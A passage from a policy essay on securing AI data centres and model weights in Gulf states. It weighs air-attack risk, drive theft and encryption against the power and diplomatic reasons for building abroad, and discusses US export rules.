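An export review could address the risk of air attack before the chips leave. The 2024 programme already required assurances from the host government about safe and secure use of the technology, but its list of questions didn't cover air attack. Officials could also ask who would defend the site, who would warn the operator, and what would happen to the staff and the weights in an evacuation. Under the diffusion rule, companies were to consider adversaries who might damage their assets, though the rule's detailed requirements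 covered theft, tampering and misuse.

An attack on the building can also make it much easier for a spy to steal drives. Afterwards, firefighters and repair crews need to get in quickly, the alarms may have no power, and guards may have fled. Drives could be lying in a hall with a hole in the wall.

Even if it cannot stop a drone strike, the operator can protect the data on its drives by encrypting them and keeping the keys only in protected memory that loses its contents when the power fails. A thief who takes a drive then cannot read it. The operator can release new keys from another country once it regains control of the building. Designers have to plan for this early because it requires the right hardware and a site that can restart from a remote key. The same arrangement would give some protection if the host state or an invading army seized the machines.

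### The case for overseas sites

Access to electricity is a strong practical reason to build abroad, as IAPS expects many developers to do. A Gulf state with ample energy can supply power that an American utility may take years to provide.

The United States also has diplomatic reasons to approve these exports. BIS argued in 2024 that chips in well-protected overseas sites could support health care, education and scientific discovery. In its 2026 rule, it emphasised military cooperation and the UAE's investments in the United States. Approval also brings American suppliers customers and gives Washington influence over how the sites operate. If Washington refused, some buyers might turn to Chinese chips such as Huawei's.

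BIS has the most influence before the chips are delivered. Afterwards, it can revoke an approval and withhold new chips, but it would struggle to recover delivered chips from a country that refused to return them. Security terms should therefore be in place before the first large shipment. The UAE's approved companies can already receive chips, and the public still doesn't know what terms apply.

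The benefits also depend on what the site does. Serving users in the region requires nearby chips, but not always the developer's most capable model. A developer could run older or smaller models in the Gulf and keep its newest weights at home. Users in the Gulf would then get a less capable service or wait longer for answers from abroad.

Training the newest models in the Gulf is much harder to justify on security grounds. It would put the most valuable weights under another state's control and within range of an enemy that has already attacked data centres nearby. For some companies, cheap and plentiful power could still outweigh these risks, particularly if they could not build elsewhere. BIS could make companies weigh the risks by requiring separate approval for frontier training overseas, as the diffusion rule would have done, and by asking for the site's plans before construction starts.
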